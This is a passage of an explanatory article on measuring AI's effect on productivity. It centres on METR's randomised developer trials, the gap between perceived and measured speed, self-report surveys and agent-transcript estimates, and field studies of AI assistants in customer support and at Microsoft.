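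The 20% estimate came from an exit survey, which asked how much AI had changed the time it took to complete the issues in the experiment. Developers answered with one number, such as 2 if AI had made them twice as fast or 0.5 if it had made them half as fast. That number had to cover about 15 tasks. The accompanying exit interviews took place between a day and six weeks after the last one. (Newman writes that developers also estimated the saving after each task, but the survey asked for a single figure.)

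The trial compares two kinds of self-report, and there are good reasons to trust the logged times more. Programmers can record when they started and stopped while the task is fresh. To estimate the time AI saved, they also have to guess how long the work would have taken without it.

Errors in the logs also tend to cancel. If a developer forgets to log a tenth of the time spent on every task, both averages fall by a tenth and the ratio between them stays the same. The hourly pay gave developers the same reason to overstate their time in both conditions. To turn no effect into a 19% slowdown, they would have had to inflate their times by 19% only when they could use AI. That seems unlikely, since they believed AI was making them faster.

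Becker and colleagues checked the reported times against the length of the screen recordings. The recordings showed a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the reported times for the same tasks.

A company could copy this method fairly cheaply. The British civil servants who estimated their daily saving from Copilot answered a question much like the one in METR's exit survey. They could instead have logged how long each task took, with Copilot available for a random half of the tasks.

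### Where the time went

METR paid people to watch 143 hours of screen recordings and label what the developers were doing, to within about ten seconds. After removing broken recordings, cases of cheating, and tasks where the recording and the reported time differed by more than 20%, it had 84 hours covering 74 tasks.

With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing requests to the assistant, waiting for it and reviewing its output. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time and waiting took about 4%, which would be about 13 minutes and 6 minutes of a 143-minute task.

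They also spent more time idle. One developer reported going on Twitter while the assistant worked, and it's easy to stay there longer than the assistant needs. Newman points out that the published chart shows each activity's share of the total time, and tasks with AI allowed took longer, so developers saved less time on coding and research than it appears from the chart.

The recordings can't fully explain the slowdown, because METR labelled shorter recordings first and many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing. A breakdown of the time would be most useful for those tasks.

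Much of the wasted time went to failed attempts. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's code suggestions, and all said they had to modify AI-generated code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the result and wrote the code by hand.

To see how this can lead to a slowdown that feels like a saving, suppose that a piece of code takes 30 minutes to write by hand. Asking the assistant for it, waiting and checking takes 12 minutes per attempt, 44% of attempts are usable, and a usable one needs another 5 minutes of tidying:

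- average number of attempts: 1 ÷ 0.44 = 2.27
- average time with AI: (12 × 2.27) + 5 = about 32 minutes
- time for the successful attempt alone: 12 + 5 = 17 minutes

The developer loses two minutes on average, but will report saving 13 minutes if they remember only the attempt that worked.

### Why they didn't notice

A task might take 143 minutes with AI when it would have taken 120 without. The developer could still conclude that AI saved 20% of the time if they believed the task would have taken 179 minutes by hand, an overestimate of almost an hour. Or they could correctly estimate 120 minutes by hand but remember the task as taking 96 with AI. The exit survey can't show which mistake a developer made, or whether they made some of each.

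Two experiments with much shorter tasks suggest that people misjudge how long work with AI takes. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), one group predicted how long tasks would take and another group did them. The predictions for unaided work were about right, but work with AI took almost a minute longer than predicted. AI saved time on the difficult tasks but not on the easy ones.

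*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports a similar result for simple tasks. People predicted the tasks would take 43 seconds with AI, but they took 86. Participants who had already done a task with AI believed more strongly that AI was faster. This resembles METR's result, where experience barely changed the developers' minds, but these participants were predicting the length of tasks that took a minute or two, whereas the developers in METR's exit survey were recalling work that took hours.

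Unlike most pilot participants, the developers could draw on similar tasks they had just done both with AI and without it. But 15 tasks are far too few for one person to notice a 19% effect. The published interval implies that times for tasks with the same forecast vary so much that a developer with eight AI tasks and seven others would get a 95% interval from roughly 36% less time with AI to 120% more. Even with perfect records, about three in ten developers whom AI truly slowed by 19% would appear to have been faster with it.

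The developers forecast an average time saving of 24% and afterwards still estimated one of 20%. Noise alone would not explain an average so far off, because it would make some developers too pessimistic and others too optimistic, and their errors would roughly cancel out. Most of them seem to have kept their initial belief because nothing they experienced clearly contradicted it.

Two participants have offered explanations. One of them, Burckhardt, is a core developer of a JavaScript library for numerical computing. In *Using AI in the development of stdlib*, his account of the trial, he says he estimated a speedup of 20% to 30%. He suggests that watching an assistant build a working tool in seconds is memorable, while the time spent checking and correcting its work is spread over many small, dull moments. In the trial, for example, the assistant wrote one code-checking rule almost perfectly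 at the first attempt, then repeatedly failed to make progress on another while he supervised it.

Quentin Anthony, another participant, told Engineering Enablement, a newsletter about developer productivity, that people overestimate the speedup "because it's so much fun to use AI". He also says that after half an hour of trying to get a model to write something, people are tempted to give it another half-hour rather than abandon that effort and start again by hand. He recommends setting a ten-minute limit.

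Anthony was one of four developers who were faster with AI, and cut his time by 38%, according to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025). He had thought all along that AI was helping him, so he may have been right. But he completed only ten tasks, five of each kind. With the usual spread in times, the interval for his own result would run from about 70% less time to a third more, so his records also leave it uncertain whether AI made him faster.

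These explanations came after the results, when participants knew there was a gap to explain. But Well-Typed (2025), a Haskell consultancy with two programmers in the trial, published its account in April, before METR had released any findings. The programmer who worked on Cabal, a tool for building Haskell software, wrote that AI often produced plausible code based on the wrong idea, and called this "the biggest waste of time". He still found the tools very useful overall and planned to keep using them.

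Developers may also have confused ease with speed. One said that work with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, AI reduced the effort people reported but did not significantly reduce the time they took. If the same happened here, the developers had a sensible reason to like the tool and were wrong only about its effect on their speed.

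None of this means that people always exaggerate. In the web-server experiment by Peng and colleagues, participants underestimated how much Copilot had helped.

### Good at ranking tasks

The developers misjudged how AI would affect their speed, but their forecasts still helped predict which tasks would take longer. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI allowed and 0.59 for the others, so the forecasts account for about 41% and 35% of the variation in how long tasks took.

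Forecasts can correlate strongly with actual times and still be far off, because correlation ignores scale. If someone forecasts 30, 60 and 120 minutes for three tasks that then take 45, 90 and 180, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though every task took 50% longer than forecast. Similarly, developers could tell long tasks from short ones and still be wrong about whether AI would shorten them.

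The programmers had some idea of where AI would help more. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they forecast the largest savings, of a third or more. The slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. McKenzie's business owners, by contrast, could not identify who would gain most from a prize.

The developers' ranking rests on small groups of tasks, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on such breakdowns. Still, the ranking suggests that people running a pilot could learn more by asking staff which tasks the tool helps with most than by asking how many minutes it saves.

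### Checks on the result

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown, including faults in their own experiment. They also recalculated it in several ways:

| Version of the analysis | Increase in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Main result | 19% |
| Without the 25 early tasks that METR assigned by another method | 20% |
| Only developers who finished every assigned task | 21% |
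| Only developers who used similar editors with and without AI | 24% |
| Extreme assumptions about 27 tasks still awaiting review | 14% to 23% |

These results are reassuringly close, but leaving out only the developers who failed to finish a task without AI gives 42%. Also leaving out those who failed to finish one with AI brings the figure back to 21%. Estimates for part of the sample can change a lot when a few people are removed.

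Developers may have been slower with AI because they did more thorough work. They wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour of forecast work when they had AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), and extra lines may just be padding. Those who said AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the rest, though they should have slowed down more if this explanation were right.

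Developers may also have made a special effort on the tasks without AI, as if competing with a machine. Newman argues that such enthusiasm would have faded over 15 tasks, but the slowdown didn't fade. Developers also chose the order of their tasks after METR had assigned each one to be done with or without AI. If they did the ones without AI when they were freshest, AI would look worse than it was. Nobody reported doing so, but the researchers can't rule it out.

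### Practice and overuse

The most common objection is that the developers didn't know how to use the tools. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, argued that the tools are much harder to learn than people expect. Nearly all the developers had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor. METR gave each developer basic training in a half-hour call and sent occasional tips.

The trial offers some evidence against this objection. Developers who had used Cursor before had about the same slowdown as those who hadn't, and leaving out each person's first eight AI tasks made little difference. Developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. Burckhardt, who had barely used Cursor before, also doubts that inexperience played a major role.

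There is hardly any evidence about developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience. The paper's chart shows their tasks taking about 25% less time with AI, but those tasks all came from one developer. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed that developer down, and including their tasks moves the estimate to roughly no change.

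The trial was also too short for developers to become expert at using AI. On average, each spent fewer than 20 hours on tasks that allowed it, so the trial can't show what happens after several hundred hours. A comparison at that point would also be hard to interpret. People who rely on AI for that long may get slower without it, which would make AI look more helpful even if they were no faster with it than before.

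Some developers probably used AI too much. METR's instructions let them decide how much to use it, but Well-Typed recalls that METR encouraged its programmers to use AI "as much as possible". Burckhardt admits he was overeager, partly because he wanted to learn Cursor. In the exit survey, developers responsible for 70 of the tasks said they had used AI as normal, while those responsible for the other 176 said they had been experimenting or using it as much as they could. The first group had a smaller slowdown, but AI didn't speed them up.

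The setup may also have prevented a better way of working. Burckhardt says recording his screen and tracking his time for a single task meant he had to watch the assistant work. He has since started giving an assistant a job and doing something else until it finishes. METR let developers work on several tasks at once, but a developer who is recording one task has little reason to start another. The assistants of early 2025 also needed more supervision than later ones.

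### Short tasks in familiar code

Developers said the tasks were normal work but on the small side, because METR had asked them to break up anything large. The trial also left out other parts of the job, such as reviewing colleagues' code and discussing designs. It isn't clear which way these limits bias the result. Small, well-defined tasks are easier for an AI assistant, but also for a developer who has known the code for five years.

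The developers' familiarity with the code probably explains more. Their slowdowns were larger on familiar kinds of tasks and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. Experts on a project work quickly by themselves, so an assistant has less time to save. They also know unwritten rules that the assistant doesn't, such as which odd-looking line must stay because older data depends on it. One developer compared AI to a new contributor, who doesn't know where in the project a change belongs.

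High standards add to the problem. Goedecke observes in *METR's AI productivity study is really good* that nearly all the named projects are libraries or compilers, which other programmers build on. Their maintainers expect tests, documentation and a consistent style, so code that merely works isn't finished. Someone writing a one-off script or starting a new app can accept much more of what an assistant produces.

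Participants did report large savings on unfamiliar work. A developer who had never used Git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change, thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Burckhardt used AI to write commands for a tool whose manual he had looked up many times. The Cabal programmer at Well-Typed wanted to check that many similar pieces of code had the right structure. AI helped him write a script to extract them, in a language he hardly knew, and then found several mistakes that were hard to spot by eye. He estimated that the script alone would have taken him several hours without AI.

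These estimates are also counterfactual, and the people who made them had little experience of doing such jobs by hand. But they fit the pattern in the measured times and cover a kind of work that the trial mostly left out. A company whose staff often move between unfamiliar projects can't assume that AI would have slowed them down, even with the tools of early 2025.

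## The repeat trial that could not keep its comparison

METR started a second trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools did better than those of early 2025. The design was similar, and METR again randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. Ten of the original 16 developers returned and 47 new ones joined. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, each holding one project's code. The first trial had concentrated on large, mature projects, but some of the newcomers' projects were smaller and younger.

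The way people worked was also changing. During 2025, many open-source developers took up agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can carry out a job of many steps while the developer does something else. (This Codex is not the older model of the same name behind the first GitHub Copilot.)

In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues released the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and called the data an unreliable signal of AI's effect on productivity.

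| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Time for a two-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 143 minutes |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 98 minutes |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 115 minutes |

A minus sign here means that tasks took less time with AI. METR describes the result as "a speedup of -18%", which would literally be a slowdown, so people can easily repost it the wrong way round. Taking 18% less time means finishing about 22% more work per hour. Both intervals in the second trial include zero, but some posts presented the figure as a proven 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, points out that METR did not claim this.

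The change between the trials, from +19% to −18%, is harder to dismiss. If the two estimates were independent, chance would produce a gap that wide only about one time in forty. But the second estimate covers only the ten of the original 16 who chose to return.

### The tasks nobody submitted

More developers than before told METR they did not want to do half their work without AI, even if they were paid and chose the tasks themselves. Some declined to join and others left. Of those who stayed, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One left out any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

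To see what this does to the estimate, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI cuts two of them to one hour each, and takes 10% off the other eight. The developer keeps the first two out of the trial:

- all ten tasks by hand: 10 × 4 = 40 hours
- all ten with AI: (2 × 1) + (8 × 3.6) = 30.8 hours, a saving of 23%
- the eight submitted tasks by hand: 8 × 4 = 32 hours
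- the eight submitted tasks with AI: 8 × 3.6 = 28.8 hours, a saving of 10%

The trial would show a saving of 10% when the true figure is 23%. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would make the estimate more precise without correcting it, because random assignment balances only the tasks that developers submit. The trial would also underestimate the saving if AI helps the developers who refuse to take part more than it helps the rest.

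Some of this already happened in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and large, open-ended ones that were hard to define in advance. The 19% slowdown may therefore also be somewhat too pessimistic for those developers' work as a whole.

This assumes that AI helps most with the missing tasks. Developers withheld tasks based on how much they expected AI to help, and expectations in the first trial were far too high. But the estimate will still be too low as long as developers can rank their tasks roughly correctly by time saved, even if they overestimate every saving. In the first trial they could, since AI caused no slowdown on the tasks with the largest forecast savings.

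An outside reanalysis of the second trial's data supports the same conclusion. It estimates a time saving of about 6% across all tasks. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The analyst chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a large difference, and gave no confidence intervals, so the true difference could easily be smaller. The cutoff also selects long tasks, because AI can save an hour only on tasks that would otherwise take at least that long.

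The same analyst estimated each developer's saving separately, and the largest was 25%. With about 14 tasks per person, the developer with the largest saving will have been partly lucky, although the statistical method allows for this by pulling individual estimates towards the average. The analyst also assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains, which gave a saving of about 20%. This figure depends on a guess about the missing data, but it gives a sense of how much selection could matter.

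There is also a limit to what withheld tasks can explain. Suppose a developer submitted half of their work, measured by how long it would take without AI, and AI saved 6% of the time on those tasks. Even if AI did the other half instantly, the total time would fall by only 53%, making the developer slightly more than twice as fast. A participant who was really three times as fast must have kept most of their work out of the trial. This limit doesn't apply to people who refused to join, who may gain the most.

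### Lower pay, unfinished tasks and unattended agents

METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. People who dislike working without AI need more pay to do it, so the cut probably drove away some of the keenest AI users. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the refusals (METR, 2026). Since the pay and the tools changed together, the trial can't show how much each contributed.

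Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. This can reverse a result. Suppose a developer forecasts two hours for each of four tasks, which without AI would take 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 6 hours, an average of three. With AI they would average 2.4 hours, a saving of 20%. If the developer gives up on the six-hour task when working without AI, the other three average two hours, and AI appears to make the work 20% slower. The forecast adjustment METR used in its first trial would not correct this, because all four forecasts were the same.

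Agents also made timekeeping harder. A developer might spend ten minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and do an unrelated job during the 50 minutes it runs. For a task that would take 40 minutes by hand, AI appears to add 50% to the time if the developer logs the full hour, and to save 75% if they log only the ten minutes. The shorter entry is closer to the time the developer spent on the task, but some participants told METR they found it hard to report their time when they worked like this.

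METR considered the unfinished tasks and timekeeping less serious than the refusals, and concluded that its estimates of the time saved were probably a lower bound. Most of the known problems would make the estimates too low, but not all of them. Some developers said they now attempted kinds of task that suited agents better. If they submitted those, the measured saving would be larger than the saving on their old mix of work. Others said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, and a comparison of completion times does not capture that difference.

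### What 349 technical workers said

While the trial was breaking down, METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

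METR separated speed from value because someone can answer accurately about speed and still give a misleading impression of what they gained. In one of its examples, an academic spends 4 hours of the week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. In a 40-hour week, with AI making no difference to the other 36 hours:

- time the week's work would have taken without AI: 36 + (4 × 30) = 156 hours
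- gain in speed: 156 ÷ 40 = 3.9 times

But the academic would never have spent 120 hours on that website. If the website is worth about as much to them as five hours of research, they have produced the equivalent of 41 hours' work in 40, a value gain of 2.5%.

The gap is smaller when people want the extra work. Suppose an engineer with a ten-hour day writes documents, which take an hour each, and pull requests, which take five. AI cuts a pull request to one hour, and the engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work. Daily output rises from five documents and one pull request to five of each. That would have taken 30 hours without AI, so the engineer can truthfully report being three times as fast. METR measures value in this example as the square root of documents multiplied by pull requests, so extra output of one kind is a poor substitute for the other. By that measure, value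 rises from √5 to √25, a factor of about 2.2.

It is therefore believable that the median was 3 for speed and 2 or less for value. METR had expected an even wider gap because it thought many people would spend time on things like the website.

### How far to trust the answers

Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded. The rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts, and METR also recruited through X. People who answer a long survey about AI and productivity have probably thought about the subject more than most, or hold unusual views on it. About 70% of participants received money, $200 on average, but this didn't solve the problem.

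METR checked whether each person's answers agreed with one another. It asked about value in three ways:

- how many months last month's work would have taken without AI
- how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would need as a replacement
- what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI

Someone who says last month's work would have taken two months without AI should also say they would have produced about half as much value without it. The answers to these two questions differed noticeably across the sample, though people who gave high answers to one tended to give fairly high answers to the other.

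METR also checked the responses for errors, such as reporting more experience with AI agents than with AI tools in general, or working time that added up to at least 150%. It removed 10 of the original 359 respondents for making too many errors. Only about a third made none. Most of METR's main findings barely change with a stricter or looser filter, but the median for speed can change more.

Consistency is a weak test of accuracy in any case, because a respondent who wrongly believes that AI has doubled the value of their work can answer all three questions consistently.

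METR's staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. They knew about the first trial, so they may have corrected for the tendency to overestimate. Or they may have corrected too far, or done work that AI helped with less. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If that explanation is right, people's survey answers depend partly on what they have read about other people's mistakes, which is a problem for any employer who wants to compare surveys from different teams.

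At the other extreme, seven people gave at least two answers claiming that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR examined each case:

- It could see the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.
- It was suspicious of two more, because their claims did not match what it knew of the agents' abilities.
- One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR thought this was a gain in quantity more than in value.
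- The other two had given too little information to judge.

None of the seven claims held up as stated, which is a poor result for a self-report. But these were the most extreme answers, and exaggeration in them doesn't show that someone who answered 1.5 was exaggerating too.

Survey respondents recalled a value gain of 1.3 times in March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. In March 2025, the first trial was at its midpoint, and AI was slowing down Becker and colleagues' developers. The survey respondents were mostly different people doing different work, so 1.3 could still be right for them. The rise from 1.3 to 2 is somewhat more believable than either number, since a person who always exaggerates by the same proportion would still get the trend right. But respondents might also have reported a rise simply because they had heard that AI was improving.

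METR also tried to check the answers by asking participants what share of their salary they would give up to keep AI tools for a month. The median was 29%. That suggests they valued the tools, but nobody had to pay, and METR used an AI model to estimate most of the salaries. Employees also have little reason to pay for a gain that goes mainly to their employer.

### Estimating from the agents' own records

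Amy Deng, a researcher at METR, tried a method that needs neither a no-AI group nor much of anybody's time. Claude Code keeps a transcript of each session. Deng collected 5,305 of them, produced by seven METR technical staff in January 2026, and calculated:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time spent with AI

For the denominator, Deng counted every ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message, and counted it once even if they were using several agents. For the numerator, one AI model summarised each transcript and another estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. The second model's instructions excluded failed or abandoned work and time spent setting up agents.

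The factor ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. Deng reasonably treats it as a soft upper limit on the true gain, partly because the transcripts omit everything people did without Claude Code. If someone codes for four hours at four times the speed and spends four hours in meetings, they do 20 hours' worth of work in eight, a gain of 2.5 times rather than 4.

The transcripts also include work that nobody would otherwise have done. In a sample of eight pull requests from one staff member, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. The most extreme session Deng examined had a factor of 196. The user sent two messages asking the agent to evaluate 23 software tools, which the model estimated would take 785 minutes without AI. Very few people would have spent 13 hours doing that by hand.

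The counterfactual is still a guess, made by a model instead of a participant. Deng compared it with 34 staff estimates, which were also guesses, and it was typically within a factor of two or three of them, usually higher. When several staff members estimated their own savings at the end of a day, all of them gave lower figures than the transcript method did, so self-reports are not always the most optimistic evidence available.

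The top of the range is implausible as a measure of output. The person with the highest factor, about 11.6, used Claude Code for around 11.3 hours a day on 26 days in January. If all those hours were the person's own time, that factor would mean they did about 3,400 hours' worth of work that month, close to two working years.

That person also typically ran more than 2 main agents at once, while the others ran between 1 and 1.5. People who ran more agents had higher factors, which suggests that METR's trials missed some of the benefit by measuring one task at a time. But someone with spare agents may give them less important jobs.

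### Tools that change faster than a trial

A longer trial gives people more practice, but by the end they are using different tools from the ones they started with. Suppose the share of developers' time saved by AI rose steadily from 5% at the start of a six-month trial to 25% at the end. The average saving would be about 15%, but the actual saving would be close to that only around the middle of the trial. If the analysis took another three months, even the 25% could be out of date by the time the results were published. Analysts could estimate the saving for each month separately, but 800 tasks over six months is only about 130 a month, so each estimate would be very imprecise.

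The developers who could best show what a practised user gains from AI are the hardest to recruit for a comparison. Critics of the first trial said its developers hadn't used the tools enough. A few months later, METR could find plenty of people who had, but many of them no longer wanted to work without AI. One participant in the second trial compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Developers also give up more by working without the tools as the tools improve.

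METR has proposed several solutions, including shorter trials with higher pay. These would probably persuade more people to follow the rules, since a keen user may tolerate two days without AI but not two months. They would also finish before the tools changed much. But they would bring back the weaknesses of short trials, above all that rare and long tasks never come up.

Another option is to assign people instead of tasks, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody could then withhold a task to avoid the coin flip. But recruiting would be harder, because half the participants would have to give up AI completely, and the trial would have less statistical power. With 57 people split into two groups, and a standard deviation in people's average times of half the overall average, the confidence interval would extend about 26 percentage points either side of the estimate,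 unless METR could adjust for how fast each person normally works.

Using ordinary work records avoids the need to recruit participants, but it requires strong assumptions. METR researcher Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model estimates that their output rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The model assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be.

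That assumption is doubtful. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is padded by a factor of 1.83, near the middle of that range, useful output rose by a factor of only 4.4, and a version of the model in which AI helps less with important code gives a gain of 1.8 to 2.1 times. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5 times, but other METR researchers disagree.

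METR also used internal records and interviews to measure progress at a whole company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. This pace doesn't measure the time an employee saves, because computing power and many other things also affect it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

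Tests of what agents can do alone are easier to repeat, but they don't measure what people gain from using agents. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written code changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. The abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

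The most promising proposal is probably to give everyone the same fixed task. Participants can't withhold tasks they don't choose, and researchers can score all the results the same way. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a forum post, suggests repeating a set of 50 one-hour tasks for every new model, at about $10,000 per round. Each round would need new engineers, since anyone repeating a task would be faster. Using two or three engineers per task would give a better estimate but double or triple the cost.

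METR has now piloted a version in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that trains an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

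This removes the main reason for refusing to take part, but it changes what the trial measures. The 1.8 is one model's advantage over another on a single job with a clear score, and it would be the same whether Opus 4.6 had made people faster or slower than working alone. To estimate the gain over no AI, METR would have to multiply a series of such comparisons, going back to a model that somebody had tested against unaided work on similar tasks. Errors would multiply too, so if each of three comparisons were 20% too high, the final estimate would be 73% too high.

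## Effects followed for months: customer support and software projects

METR struggled partly because it asked people to give up a tool they already relied on. A company that introduces a tool gradually avoids this problem because some staff use it while others wait, and the company's records show how much each group gets done. Researchers have followed such records for months in customer support and software development.

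If the customer support study had ended after a month, its estimate of the average gain would have been about right. Two weeks of data from Microsoft would have shown almost no effect, because hardly anyone had signed up. A month of data from open-source software would have shown the amount of new code at least tripling, but that gain disappeared soon afterwards.

### A support tool introduced one person at a time

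*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support workers at a large business-software company. Most worked in the Philippines, answering technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. From autumn 2020, the company gave many of them an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3, which is now long out of date. The assistant's makers had trained it further on past support chats, giving extra weight to those of the best workers. It suggested replies and linked to technical documents, but workers could ignore it.

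Only two people ran the training sessions, and managers avoided sending a whole team at once. In an average team, the share of workers with the assistant rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021. So for several months, some workers had the assistant while others doing the same job in the same office did not.

The company's records show how many chats each person resolved per hour. The apparent gain depends heavily on the comparison:

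| Comparison | Apparent gain |
|---|---|
| Workers with the assistant (2.5 chats an hour) against those who never got it (1.7) | 47% |
| Workers after getting the assistant (2.5) against before (2.0) | 25% |
| Adjusted for month and location | 24% |
| Each worker against their own record, also adjusted for experience | 15% |

The 47% is too high because managers tended to give the assistant to people who were already more productive. The before-and-after comparison gives the assistant credit for improvement that comes with experience anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed both errors with a version of the difference-in-differences method from the *Dear Diary* trial:

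chats resolved per hour = worker effect + month effect + experience effect + β × AI + error

*AI* is 1 in months when the worker has the assistant and 0 otherwise. The worker effect accounts for lasting differences in ability, and the month effect accounts for anything that affects all workers that month, such as tax season. The estimate of β is 0.30 chats an hour, or 15% of the earlier average of 1.97.

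Managers could still have given early access to workers who were about to improve. To guard against this, the researchers also ran the analysis using the date each worker's team first got access. This gave a larger gain of 0.55 chats an hour, so the true gain could be well above 15%.

The assistant cut the average chat, which took 43 minutes, by 3.7 minutes, or about 9%. Workers handled 15% more chats an hour, compared with the roughly 9% more that shorter chats alone would allow, because they could also keep more conversations going at once. A questionnaire about minutes saved per chat would have missed the gain from handling more chats at once. Customers' ratings and the share of chats resolved barely changed on average.

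### A quick gain, mostly for beginners

Most of the gain came in the first month, without the long wait described in the 11-week claim. The gain grew slightly in the second month and then held steady until the data ended.

A month was enough partly because support work repeats quickly. At 2.4 chats an hour, a worker handles about 19 in an eight-hour day. The assistant shortened chats most, by 14%, on moderately unusual topics, which made up 15% of chats. A worker would get nearly three of these a day, so even a short trial would have included plenty.

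The results depended much more on who took part than on how long the trial ran. Workers in the bottom fifth for skill resolved 36% more chats an hour with the assistant. Those in the top fifth showed no significant change in chats resolved per hour, but they resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats and got slightly lower customer ratings. People in their first month in the job resolved 0.7 more chats an hour, while people with more than a year's experience showed no gain. A year-long pilot with only the best workers could have led the company to conclude that the assistant didn't help.

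*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, shows a similar split. Using AI cut response times by about 12% for the weakest fifth of workers but lengthened them by about 9% for the strongest. The strongest workers' customers also became 3.5 percentage points more likely to get in touch again within ten minutes, which suggests more of their problems remained unsolved.

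Although the average gain in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study held steady, new recruits appeared to learn faster with the assistant. After two months, recruits who had it from the start were resolving 2.5 chats an hour, a level that those who never had it took eight to ten months to reach. This comparison is weaker evidence than the 15% average gain because it involves different people, many of them hired at different times. But workers who got the assistant in their fifth month also started improving faster then, which makes differences between the recruits a less likely explanation.

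Workers also changed how they used the assistant. On average they followed 38% of its suggestions. The third who were most reluctant at first followed fewer than 20%, but they increased that share by more than half within five months. Long-serving staff started out more sceptical than newcomers but caught up with them over the same period.

Workers who followed more suggestions didn't always do better work. The best workers increased their use of the assistant as fast as everyone else, although the quality of their chats had fallen slightly. They may have accepted an adequate reply to save the effort of writing a better one. The company uses its best workers' chats to train later versions of the assistant, so this habit could eventually make the assistant worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of that during the study, but such a decline would take years to show up.

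### When the assistant went down

The assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes or hours, which let the researchers test whether workers had learned from it. If workers had only been copying its replies, then during these outages their chats should have become as slow as they were before they had the assistant.

During outages, when the assistant could make no suggestions, workers who had had it for a month were not much faster than before they got it. After three months, they were clearly faster during outages. The improvement came from workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the beginning, while those who mostly ignored them showed none. A one-month trial would have measured the gain in output fairly well but missed most of this learning.

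It is believable that workers learned something, but the outages can't show how much. Chats were about 15% to 25% shorter during outages but only 10% to 15% shorter when the assistant was working, which, taken literally, means people did better without it. Outages were rare, so these estimates are imprecise, and the chats during them may have been easier. The records for individual chats also don't show whether the customer's problem was solved.

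### Eight months at Microsoft, and a few weeks of use

Programmers complete far fewer countable tasks than support staff do. Before Microsoft's trial of GitHub Copilot, the company's developers averaged 0.86 pull requests a week, and in most weeks they completed none. This makes a gain much harder to detect, even with thousands of people.

Microsoft's trial is one of the three behind the 26% gain in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. All three tested the Copilot of 2022 and 2023, which mainly completed code as people typed. The companies randomly chose who got access, or who got it first, and counted pull requests. The table gives the estimated change among developers who took up the tool. (The samples add up to slightly more than the 4,867 developers in the combined result.)

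| Company | Dates | Developers | Earlier pull requests per week | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sept 2022–Apr 2023 | 1,746 | 0.86 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | Jul–Dec 2023 | 320 | 0.13 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
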